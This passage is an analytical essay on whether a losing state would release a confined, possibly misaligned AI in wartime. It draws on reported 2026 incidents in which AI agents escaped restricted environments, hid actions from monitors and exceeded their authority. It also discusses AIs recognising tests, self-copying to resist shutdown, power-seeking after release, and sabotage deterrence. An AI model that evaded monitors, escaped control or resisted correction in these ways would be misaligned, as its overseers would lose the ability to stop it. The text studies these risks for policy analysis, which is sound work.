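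OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so it reduces the work a company can get from a fixed number of computers by about 17%. The models of AI races assume that safety measures slow developers down, and this is one of the few published figures for how much. The loss is small enough that a company might accept it for years, but a general whose AI was defending a city might want that computing power back.

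A second pause began in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI reported that it had repaired these flaws and had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

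OpenAI itself decided to restart training. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed the company's internal systems earlier in the year. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every such flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but by late October the two groups had not verified this.

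Both pauses have therefore ended. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. But from 1 October it trained its most advanced models with less internet access than before. Competitors kept working throughout, so these are real cases of an owner tightening limits even though doing so weakened its position somewhat.

OpenAI probably gave up little by pausing for 11 days, though. A pause of that length would use up nearly a fifth of a two-month lead over the nearest rival. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not had to stay paused while another company overtook it. It also had strong reasons to stop that were unrelated to catastrophe. Its agents had broken into another company's computers, so it could expect lawsuits and official investigations, which would worry a government at war much less.

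Each pause also followed a break-out that staff could see and investigate. In the release inequality, such an incident raises the owner's estimate of p, so the owner holds back. This is encouraging because it suggests that clear warnings change decisions. But it offers little reassurance about an AI that behaves well until its owner releases it, since there would be no incident to investigate beforehand.

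### A finished model left unreleased

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. This is closer to the opening case than the pauses in training were, because OpenAI had a finished system with a known fault and chose not to release it widely.

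OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also contrasts with the *Intelligence Rising* games, in which no team about to deploy its most advanced AI accepted the offer to wait. Real executives may be more cautious than players, or the model may not have offered enough of an advantage to tempt OpenAI to release it. OpenAI could also keep serving customers with a model already on the market, whereas the losing state has no second AI to fall back on. A company that cancels a public release can still use the model internally, and most of the danger may come from that use.

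Anthropic also held back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it reported that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Six months earlier, it had given up its general promise to pause. This is a reason for assessors not to read too much into either fact, since a company can do what it promised even after dropping the promise, or look for ways around a promise it formally keeps.

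### Calls to slow down together

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, but the other two steps require others to agree.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he also thought developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

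This is roughly how companies would behave in a trust dilemma. Each will take a step alone if it gives up little by doing so, but makes larger sacrifices depend on what the others do. The exchange may have made Anthropic and OpenAI each a little more confident that the other would hold back, but it can't have made them much more confident, because a company that intended to race would also gain by persuading its rivals to slow down. The pauses are better evidence than the statements because the companies gave something up by pausing.

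One refusal can also block an agreement that most parties would accept. Suppose five companies could build the most advanced models, and four of them would slow down if everyone did. If the fifth refuses, all five keep going. In a war between two states, each side needs only one other party to agree, but that party is its enemy.

### From peacetime rivalry to war

The release inequality is compatible with both the pauses and the prediction that owners will release dangerous AIs. The developer in the earlier example, with a 50% chance of losing its lead to a somewhat careless rival, would accept a risk of about 7%, while the leaders of the losing state would accept 44%. A company that stopped at a 10% risk and a government that went ahead at 40% could therefore be following the same rule. So restraint by companies in 2026 should only slightly lower an assessor's estimate of the chance that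 a desperate state would release its AI.

The loosening of promises in peacetime seems more worrying, because it suggests that a promise written in advance will probably not survive a war. If the prospect of losing a commercial lead was enough to make Anthropic qualify its promise to pause, the prospect of losing a capital city should be enough to make a government abandon one. It is much less clear what an owner would do with fresh evidence of danger. The changes so far have mostly been to documents, and when OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to do with systems that had just misbehaved, they tightened the limits.

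The AIs of 2026 are also a poor substitute for the one in the sealed building. OpenAI could stop its models, find out how they had got out and fix the holes. Loosening their limits is therefore less reckless than it would be with a more capable AI, because mistakes can still be corrected. Pausing is also an easier choice because it works. An owner who doubted whether it could regain control would have a stronger reason not to release its AI, but if it did release it, it might be unable to pause it.

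In a war, a company might not be the one to decide whether to release a confined AI. Once US forces relied on a developer's model, the developer could still pause its own training, but under Trump's June memorandum it could no longer withdraw the model from the battlefield on its own authority. The caution of a few executives would then matter much less than that of the generals and ministers who depended on the AI.

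## Tracing how a released AI becomes dangerous

The release inequality treats p, the chance that a release ends in loss of control, as a single number for the leaders to guess. They could make a better guess by splitting it into the steps that loss of control requires. In the opening case, the AI would have to be misaligned without the tests showing it, then use its new powers against its owner's wishes, and the owner would have to fail to stop it. Preventing any one of these steps would prevent loss of control, but a war makes each of them more likely.

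### Tests that a crisis cuts short

The leaders would have trouble settling their doubts about the AI's goals even in peacetime. Developers shape much of an AI's behaviour by rewarding good results, so they learn what it does but not why. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and that an AI may act very differently in conditions it hasn't met before. The AI in the sealed building has answered typed questions for years but has never commanded an army, so its good behaviour, even if sincere, is weak evidence of how it would run a war.

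The most advanced AIs of 2026 can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently. Suppose the leaders see a 40% chance that their AI is misaligned. A full set of tests would catch 80% of misaligned AIs and pass every aligned one, so a pass would lower the chance of misalignment to about 12%. If the crisis leaves time for only a few tests, and the AI recognises most of those, they might catch just 20% of misaligned AIs, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 35%. The adviser could then tell the leaders that the AI had passed, even though they would know hardly more than before.

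Being able to examine the AI's goals directly would break this link. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes techniques that train a separate program to read what a model represents from its internal activity rather than its answers. It is unclear whether such a program could recognise a hidden goal in an AI that outperforms its engineers. Finishing the tests before a war would also help, because the engineers could then spend months investigating a suspicious result.

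### Why an AI might seek military power

When the leaders release the AI, they also tell it to defeat an enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a self-improving AI would tend to seek military power even if nobody asked it to. A *convergent goal* is one that AIs with very different final aims would all develop, because it helps achieve nearly all of those aims.

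Turchin and Denkenberger's argument begins with an AI whose aims cover the whole Earth or have no end date. Sooner or later, other groups will be in its way. Its owners can switch it off, states can attack it, and other teams may build a rival AI. To be sure of achieving its aims, it needs the means to kill these opponents or overcome their will without negotiating, which is roughly what they mean by militarization. They think this applies to a benevolent AI too, because it can't protect everyone from other AIs unless its power reaches everyone. An AI with more modest aims would have to behave the same way until the contest was over, or lose to one that did. They compare this to civilians putting on uniforms in wartime.

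An AI that starts with peaceful aims might take a long time to reach this point, but a wartime owner gives it military aims on the first day. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that it might never give them up. It could keep arming against its own copies or imaginary enemies, much as the Soviet Union spent on its army what it had promised its workers. They also point out that if each side orders its AI to destroy the other, the two AIs together are equivalent to one with the goal of killing everybody.

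The argument can be disputed at several points. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss Sharadin's objection that extreme power generally serves an AI's goals no better than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity has downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for an AI far superior to humans, and that extreme power does help with an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure", unlike a closed-ended one such as "have fun tonight". Sharadin's point about downsides is a good one for an AI that has to seize power by itself, but it is much weaker after a release, because the owner has already handed over much of that power.

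An AI might also act on many habits picked up in training, each applying only in certain situations, rather than maximise a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this could make extreme power-seeking less likely, but they expect a very capable AI to be able to plan. And habits learned in training can include seeking power.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions whether an AI would want to improve itself, because an AI able to do so would have the same reasons as humans to fear a more capable system. Turchin and Denkenberger also noted that an AI that builds a more capable successor may be unable to switch it off, but they concluded that the AI would find a way to control its successors. If Salib is right, runaway self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. But a released AI that was losing to the enemy's AI might accept the danger of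 building a successor for the same reasons its owner accepted the danger of releasing it. It could also do great harm without improving itself if it already ran the drone factories.

The leaders could weaken this link by giving the AI narrow orders with a time limit. An AI told to "shoot down missiles over the capital until dawn" has less reason to gather power than one told to "win the war". But a misaligned AI has goals other than the ones in its orders, so narrow orders would help only if the AI adopted them as its own goals.

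### What the owner hands over

According to Turchin and Denkenberger, an AI that rebels early has to escape and improve itself at the same time, and both are difficult. It should be small, agile and attentive to the outside world to escape, but it needs a larger program and a long time to concentrate on its own workings to improve itself. It also makes enemies of its creators. An AI whose owners help it avoids these difficulties, and its owners will even repair it if it breaks down. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect such AIs to beat those that have to escape. They think the owners who help will most likely be armed forces, which want power over the outside world. The AI could still turn on its owners after they had won together.

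If they are right, a misaligned AI would do better to wait for release than to escape. The leaders in the opening case would give it electricity, factories, passwords and soldiers who follow its orders. An escaped AI would have to steal or earn these while people hunted for it. A released misaligned AI would also have good reason to fight loyally while the enemy threatened it too. The most dangerous time might therefore be just after victory, when the leaders had most reason to be grateful to it.

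The owner could break this link by keeping control of something the AI needs. For example, a unit outside the AI's command could control the power supply to its computers and deliver ammunition to its drones one day's supply at a time. This would slow operations somewhat, and officers would be under constant pressure to give the unit's job to the AI as well.

### Whether the owner could take control back

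An AI is harder to recall once it has copied itself. Dubber and Lazar (2025), as summarised in *AI in War and by the Military*, argue that military AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations by themselves differ from physical weapons. Such agents can copy themselves, spread their work across many computers and keep spare copies of their data. If 200 copies exist and the owner has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them is only about 13%.

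A superintelligence might also persuade people to leave it switched on. Rendall and his colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that the AI could send copies of itself to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and offer to help them dominate the world. A government that wanted to delete the AI after winning its war might then have to deal with another government that was losing a war and wanted to keep it.

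Copies of the AI matter less if each one needs a large data centre to run, because there are few such places and people can cut off their power. An owner could therefore limit the AI to a few sites and keep people at each one who are able to shut it down.

A powerful enough AI might not need copies to be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman warn that an AI that could defeat every military would also threaten the state that built it. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general. But to get so far ahead of every other advanced AI, and of any alliance against it, the AI would probably have had to improve extremely fast. Control methods that worked on an earlier version might fail on one many times more capable, and the engineers would have very little time to invent new ones.

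But the leaders only want to save their capital, and an AI might manage that while still being too weak to resist its owner. This is the best reason to think that a wartime release could go well. The strength of this reason depends on what the AI controls. If the AI already gives the owner's army its orders, it may not need to be stronger than the army to resist it.

Rendall and his colleagues cite incident reports from OpenAI, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute in which AI agents acted beyond their authority on real systems in 2026. These incidents are good evidence that a capable AI may break rules it knows about when this helps it succeed at a task, even if nobody wanted it to. A written limit on a released AI's authority would therefore not be enough. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would seek lasting power or resist being switched off, because the agents seem to have been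 pursuing rewards and people were able to stop them. We also can't tell from a few known cases how often agents stay within their limits.

### Putting numbers on the links

Suppose the leaders' AI has passed the shortened tests, which leaves a 35% chance that it is misaligned. If it is, they estimate a 70% chance that it will turn its powers against their wishes, and if it does, a 60% chance that they can't stop it. Multiplying these gives a p of about 15%. With the full tests, p would be about 5%. If they limited the release enough to reduce the chance that they can't stop the AI to 5%, p would be about 1%, even with the shortened tests. All three values are well below the 44% that the leaders would accept.

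Multiplying the numbers is correct only if the leaders estimate each one assuming that the earlier links have held. An AI clever enough to fool its testers is probably also good at resisting a shutdown. If that raised the 60% to 90%, p would be about 22%.

Experts disagree about all these numbers. Rendall and his colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* reports that researchers in a 2019 survey disagreed substantially about which AI catastrophes were most likely, and that their median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7. The AI may also be well aligned, since the leaders confined it because they had doubts about it, not proof that it was misaligned. An assessor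 should therefore use a range for p, perhaps 1% to 50% for a full release, and check whether the leaders' decision changes within it.

### If the enemy releases its own AI

Turchin and Denkenberger expect that a team might start its own AI prematurely if it learned that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself. They calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, the first two would be about eight hours apart. They acknowledge that few of the world's AI teams are trying to build general AI, and with ten teams the average gap would be about a month. But an enemy that already had a confined AI could respond as soon as its leaders gave the order.

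The two AIs could then fight faster than people could follow. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed suddenly, partly because of automated trading. They think two military AIs could go from a stable standoff to open attack within minutes or even milliseconds. Both AIs would probably be hidden and spread over many computers, so they could not attack each other precisely, and civilians and neutral countries would suffer as well.

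Neither side could safely switch off its AI alone. Its slow human officers would then face the enemy's machine, so a government might keep using an AI that it had begun to distrust. Turchin and Denkenberger found an early version of this problem in a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem, in which a character predicts that the superpowers will build ever larger machine brains to plan their wars. The character expects parliaments to lose their say, because the other side may take the lead while they debate a brain's request for money. To stop safely, both sides would have to switch off their AIs at about the same time, and each would need a way to check that the other had.

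### Three bad outcomes

Rendall and his colleagues argue that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. The first two dangers also existed in past arms races. They think racing increases the danger of losing control because it leaves less time for safety research, discourages rivals from working on safety together and encourages developers to loosen restraints. Secrecy also makes public debate about the risks harder.

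For the losing state in the opening case, releasing the AI would reduce the danger of defeat but increase the dangers of escalation and of losing control. It could also end badly if the AI obeyed the leaders and they used it to dominate everyone else, though they might count that as a success.

| Outcome | How it could happen in the opening case | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The AI obeys and its owner dominates | The leaders defeat the enemy, then use the AI against neighbours and their own citizens | Officers, courts or a parliament that can refuse them |
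| The AI obeys and the war escalates | The front recovers so quickly that the enemy fears for its survival and uses nuclear weapons | Limited war aims and a working line to the enemy |
| The AI stops obeying | After the victory, the AI ignores an order to give back the factories | Longer tests, less authority and fewer copies |

Other writers make similar distinctions. Martin separates catastrophes that people cause with AI from takeovers by the AI itself. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification of AI risks has separate columns for an AI that shares the aims of malevolent people and an AI that shares nobody's aims. Among the catastrophes caused by people, Martin thinks war is the biggest threat and a worldwide totalitarian state is less plausible, though he calls his ratings initial intuitions.

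Katzke and Futerman take domination more seriously. They argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreign armies. This would make a coup far more likely to succeed, so leaders who released an AI to save a democracy could end up abolishing that democracy.

Escalation is the easiest of the three to overlook, because p doesn't include it. Rendall and his colleagues note that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so both sides could believe they were winning. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the enemy had already broken into its systems. If releasing an obedient AI had a 20% chance of causing a nuclear catastrophe, the highest risk of losing control that leaders should accept would fall from 44% to 30%. If the chance of such a catastrophe were above 44%, they should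 not release even an AI they trusted completely.

### Why a more obedient AI can be more dangerous

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many techniques for preventing misalignment increase the danger of misuse. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that doesn't reliably do what he wants, and training the AI to follow instructions solves that problem. People who control the training can also use these techniques to replace an AI's harmless goals with harmful ones. Making an AI *corrigible*, so that it lets people correct it, has a similar drawback, because anyone who can correct an AI can also redirect it.

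What a released AI does depends largely on whether its goals change when its owner's do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI statically aligned if its goals match its owner's at present, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching when the owner's goals change. Suppose the leaders trained their AI in peacetime, when they wanted to spare civilians, and now order it to destroy the enemy's cities. A dynamically aligned AI would obey, while a statically aligned one might refuse. Refusal would be better for the people in those cities, but the leaders would no longer fully control the AI. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should have moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, but few leaders would want such an AI in a war they were losing.

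Safer AI can also make a release more likely. If p is 60%, the leaders in the opening case keep the AI confined. If better training cuts p to 20%, they release it, and the risk of losing control through a release rises from zero to 20%. Turchin and Denkenberger make much the same point about people who want to take over the world. If nobody knew how to control an AI, even a reckless person, if rational, would wait, but a method of control would encourage him to go ahead. Better training is a clear gain only if the leaders would have released the AI anyway, or if it brings p close to zero.

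Some measures don't have this drawback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making AIs behave reliably on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, using methods that keep AIs under control, and above all improving governance. They expect that less competitive pressure and independent risk assessments would reduce both misalignment and misuse. Confinement should also reduce both risks, because it limits what a misaligned AI can do by itself and what its owner can do with an obedient one. Releasing the AI removes both limits, but leaders deciding whether to trust it will probably think only about what it might do by itself.

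## Threatening sabotage to prevent a release

The enemy in the opening case could also try to prevent a release by threatening to destroy the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a standing system of such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

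Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state's rivals have reason to stop it from building superintelligence whether or not it can control the AI. An AI outside its control would endanger everyone, and one under its control would let it do what it likes to everyone else. They think the superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and damage.

The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance what would make them escalate, so that a small attack doesn't grow into a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, open them to inspection and refrain from fortifying them. The model for the last rule is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited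 their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to strike before the AI is ready, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would last for some years, until states had better ways to check on each other.

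All of this concerns building a superintelligence. The AI in the sealed building already exists, so each of MAIM's requirements has to be reconsidered for a release.

### Seeing it in time

Training an advanced AI takes months and uses enormous data centres, so rivals have a reasonable chance of noticing. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research on the next generation of AIs. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections.

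David Abecassis doubts that rivals could rely on threats of sabotage. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he notes that some researchers think an AI's recursive self-improvement could be over before anyone identified it and responded. Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be, and a foreign government has to guess from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM allows. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a mistake does more harm under a policy of acting on what spies report.

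A release gives much less warning. The leaders could give the order in the evening and have the AI commanding drones by morning, so the enemy would have to detect the decision or the preparations for it. Suppose its spies would notice 90% of preparations, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of weeks without any. If the chance of a release in any week is 1%, only about 15% of the alarms would be real. An enemy that struck at every alarm would usually be attacking an AI whose owners had no immediate plan to release it.

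### Drawing a line that triggers action

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as knowing at once who has attacked, and find that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. One problem is "salami slicing", where a state advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack. An owner who slowly loosened an AI's limits would pose the same problem for an enemy.

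Abecassis adds that the plan is circular. Its supporters expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections, but a state can't convincingly threaten sabotage over violations it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Small early attacks would also show a rival where the line was. This is a fair reply for peacetime, when most states would rather not test the limit. But the leaders of a losing state have much less to lose by testing it, and the war may be over before they can learn anything from a series of small attacks.

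Drawing the line at intelligence recursion covers one kind of release, letting an AI improve itself. That takes thousands of copies and a great deal of computing power for a long time. Putting an AI in command of existing drones needs neither, so MAIM is much better suited to stopping self-improvement than to stopping this use of drones.

Abecassis would draw the line far earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train such a model. Rivals could monitor this more easily, though everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of AI. An earlier line might prevent anyone from having a dangerous AI to confine, but it would come too late if a state already had one.

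### Doing enough damage

Sabotage may only slow a project down, because developers can restart from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. In exercises that Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. He warns that this is a limited sample.

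Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a similar objection about physical attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr restates their argument that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an AI project has other weaknesses, because the best AI hardware depends on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years, and the largest data centres are hard to put underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that building a data centre underground takes three to five times as long.

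Blocking the supply of chips does little against an AI that is already trained. Running a model takes far fewer computers than training it, so the owner could restart a saved copy elsewhere. But tighter confinement makes an AI easier to destroy. If it exists in only one sealed building and the enemy knows where that building is, a single attack could eliminate it completely.

The objection that sabotage only causes delay is also weaker in a war than in a long race. The leaders in the opening case expect to lose their capital within weeks, so an attack that disabled the AI for a month would give the enemy what it wanted, even if the owner had a copy of the weights in a safe.

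### Keeping the attack from spreading

A rival might not carry out its threat to attack an AI project, because the attack could start a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney also observe that governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. That view may be changing, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States.

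In the opening case, the two states are already at war. The enemy is probably bombing factories and power stations every night, so its threat to bomb one more building is easy to believe but adds little to what the owner already suffers. To frighten the owner's leaders more, the enemy would have to threaten something worse than the defeat they already expect.

### Whether the threat deters building, release or neither

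Delaney later tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and gives his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones hold:

- China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
- China would then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

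Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest the threat has some chance of slowing the construction of a superintelligence. The third claim is the hardest to apply to a release. Delaney expects the United States to back down because it is doing well and could keep most of what it values under an agreement, which isn't true of a state about to lose its capital.

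Rehman and his colleagues argue that even a believable threat might fail, because a state that gives up its AI loses about as much as a state whose AI is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Its refusal to negotiate would also make its intentions plain.

The release inequality shows when the objection holds. In the opening case, holding back is worth 0.56 to the leaders, and a release with a 30% risk of losing control is worth 0.70. If a successful enemy strike on the AI put them back at 0.56, they would lose nothing by attempting a release, however likely the strike was to succeed. But a strike would also deprive them of the AI's advice. If this raised their chance of defeat from 80% to 90%, a foiled release would be worth about 0.51, and they would hold back only if they thought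 the enemy had at least a 72% chance of destroying the AI before it could act.

A state that is doing well is much easier to deter. Suppose another owner has a 20% chance of defeat with its confined AI advising it, and a 60% chance without the AI. It is tempted to release the AI because it thinks the risk of losing control is only 5%. It would still decide against a release if it thought a strike had more than about a 21% chance of success.

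Both results assume that the enemy will leave the AI alone as long as it stays confined, but this isn't guaranteed under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would disrupt a project whenever they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for it to do anything. An enemy may see a finished AI as an imminent threat for as long as its owner could release it overnight.

### How fear of an attack could hasten a release

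An owner who expects to lose the AI anyway has less reason to keep it confined. The table gives the largest risk of losing control that the same two owners would accept. It assumes that they can release the AI before the strike, and that a released AI would win if it stayed under control.

| Chance that the enemy destroys the AI if it stays confined | Owner that is doing well | Owner in the opening case |
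|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 44% |
| 25% | 17% | 45% |
| 50% | 22% | 47% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

The threat of sabotage hardly affects the losing state's decision, because that state was already close to releasing the AI. But the state that is doing well becomes willing to accept three times the risk it would accept without the threat. So the threat may do the most harm where a release was otherwise unlikely, by giving a fairly secure state a reason to act in a hurry.

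Mazarr and his colleagues saw a similar danger in the race to build superintelligence, which they feared would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A side that builds one before its rival strikes could use it to block the attack, so each side has reason to hurry. An owner with a finished AI might get this protection within hours of releasing it, since a free AI could defend itself or spread to places the enemy can't reach.

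If the enemy bombed a data centre for some other reason, the owner's leaders could easily come to believe, mistakenly, that the sealed building was next.

An owner might also respond less drastically, by storing copies of the weights at several secret sites. This would make a strike less useful and a hasty release less tempting. But each site needs guards and engineers, any of whom might steal a copy or start one up. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing the weights as a form of sabotage, but theft adds another group that could release the AI.

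### When leaders would choose to attack first

How much an owner should fear a strike depends on how often leaders would order one. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that push states towards preventive attack and applies them to AGI. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, that the change will come fast, and that whoever gets there first will keep the lead.

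Leaders who believed all this about a rival's AI would probably believe it about their own. Much the same beliefs make a strike likely and a release attractive, so both dangers would tend to rise together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, but leaving leaders ignorant is not a good alternative either.

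In the abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. MAIM mostly predicts the opposite, with the trailing state striking the leader. An assessor should therefore watch the leading state too, since it might attack a rival's project to stay ahead and might want to free its own AI to make the attack succeed.

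These findings are about peacetime rivals deciding whether to start a war. The enemy in the opening case has already started one, so the low overall figure doesn't apply to it. It needs only to learn that the AI exists and think that a release could reverse the course of the war.

### Protecting the AI instead of threatening it

In 2026, researchers at RAND looked for a less dangerous alternative to MAIM. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay roughly level and make their societies harder to damage. Both countries would also hide, disperse and defend their AI systems, which is nearly the opposite of leaving data centres exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing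 to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict progress.

Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving through many small and uneven steps, so that neither side ever faces a moment when it must strike or submit. That may well be how AI develops, but an owner can still release a slowly improved AI in one night. His plan would do more to calm an owner who fears a strike than to restrain one who is losing.

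Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is useful for comparing the owner's options. A state can avert an attack on its AI by making the attack likely to fail, by threatening to retaliate, or by making peace more attractive than attacking. Threatening to retaliate does little to prevent covert sabotage, because the victim may never find out who did it. Making the attack likely to fail usually means keeping more copies of the AI in more places, which weakens confinement.

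That makes reassurance the most promising option for an owner who would rather not release its AI. The enemy could promise to spare the AI as long as it stayed confined, much as armies have agreed to spare hospitals. The enemy would face less risk of a sudden release, and the owner would keep its adviser. But the enemy would want proof that the AI was still confined, and the owner would have to provide it without revealing where to attack.

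## Preventing a release by agreement and by rules on who may order it

Rivals who want a dangerous AI to stay confined can agree on limits and check that both sides keep them, without relying on threats. The AI's owner can also make a release hard to order. In the opening case, an agreement with the enemy might have made the leaders less eager to release the AI, and rules inside their own government might have stopped them even if they still wanted to.

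### What an agreement would forbid

Two states could agree not to build an AI they might be unable to control, or to keep such AIs confined once they had them. Katzke and Futerman favour a ban on building. Their treaty would cover only projects to develop superintelligence, because they think a treaty covering all AI would fail. Armed drones, automated hacking and AIs that can design bioweapons would need separate agreements.

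Katzke and Futerman take their reasoning from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who studied technologies with both military and civilian uses. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely. If a state also uses the technology throughout its army and economy, a close inspection exposes many other secrets. Arms control therefore works best for a technology that is easy to recognise and that little else depends on. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result.

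A released AI would meet neither condition. From outside, an AI that commands drones from the army's own computers looks like any other military software, and an inspector who examined it would see the army's plans. A confined AI is easier to check as long as it stays in one building with no outside connections. A ban on building an AI would therefore be the easiest to check, a promise to keep one in a known place would be harder, and a ban on release would be the hardest.

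### What a rival could check

Each side would monitor the other largely by satellite. Katzke and Futerman argue that each could see the other's new data centres with its existing spying equipment, so neither would have to reveal anything new. Electricity use would also help expose large training sites. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Such a site needs large power lines and gives off heat day and night.

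Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips, so that one check might catch cheating that another missed. For example, a chip could record its work, and inspectors would compare that record with what the state had declared. Both sides would need to have installed such chips beforehand and to trust that the maker had hidden nothing else in them.

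These checks could miss a lot of cheating and still be worth having. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence, and it should hold back if that chance falls below 10%. If there is also a 20% chance that China would cheat on a treaty, inspections that caught more than half of the cheating in time to stop it would be good enough. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that cheating would be harder to catch if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites or use far fewer chips.

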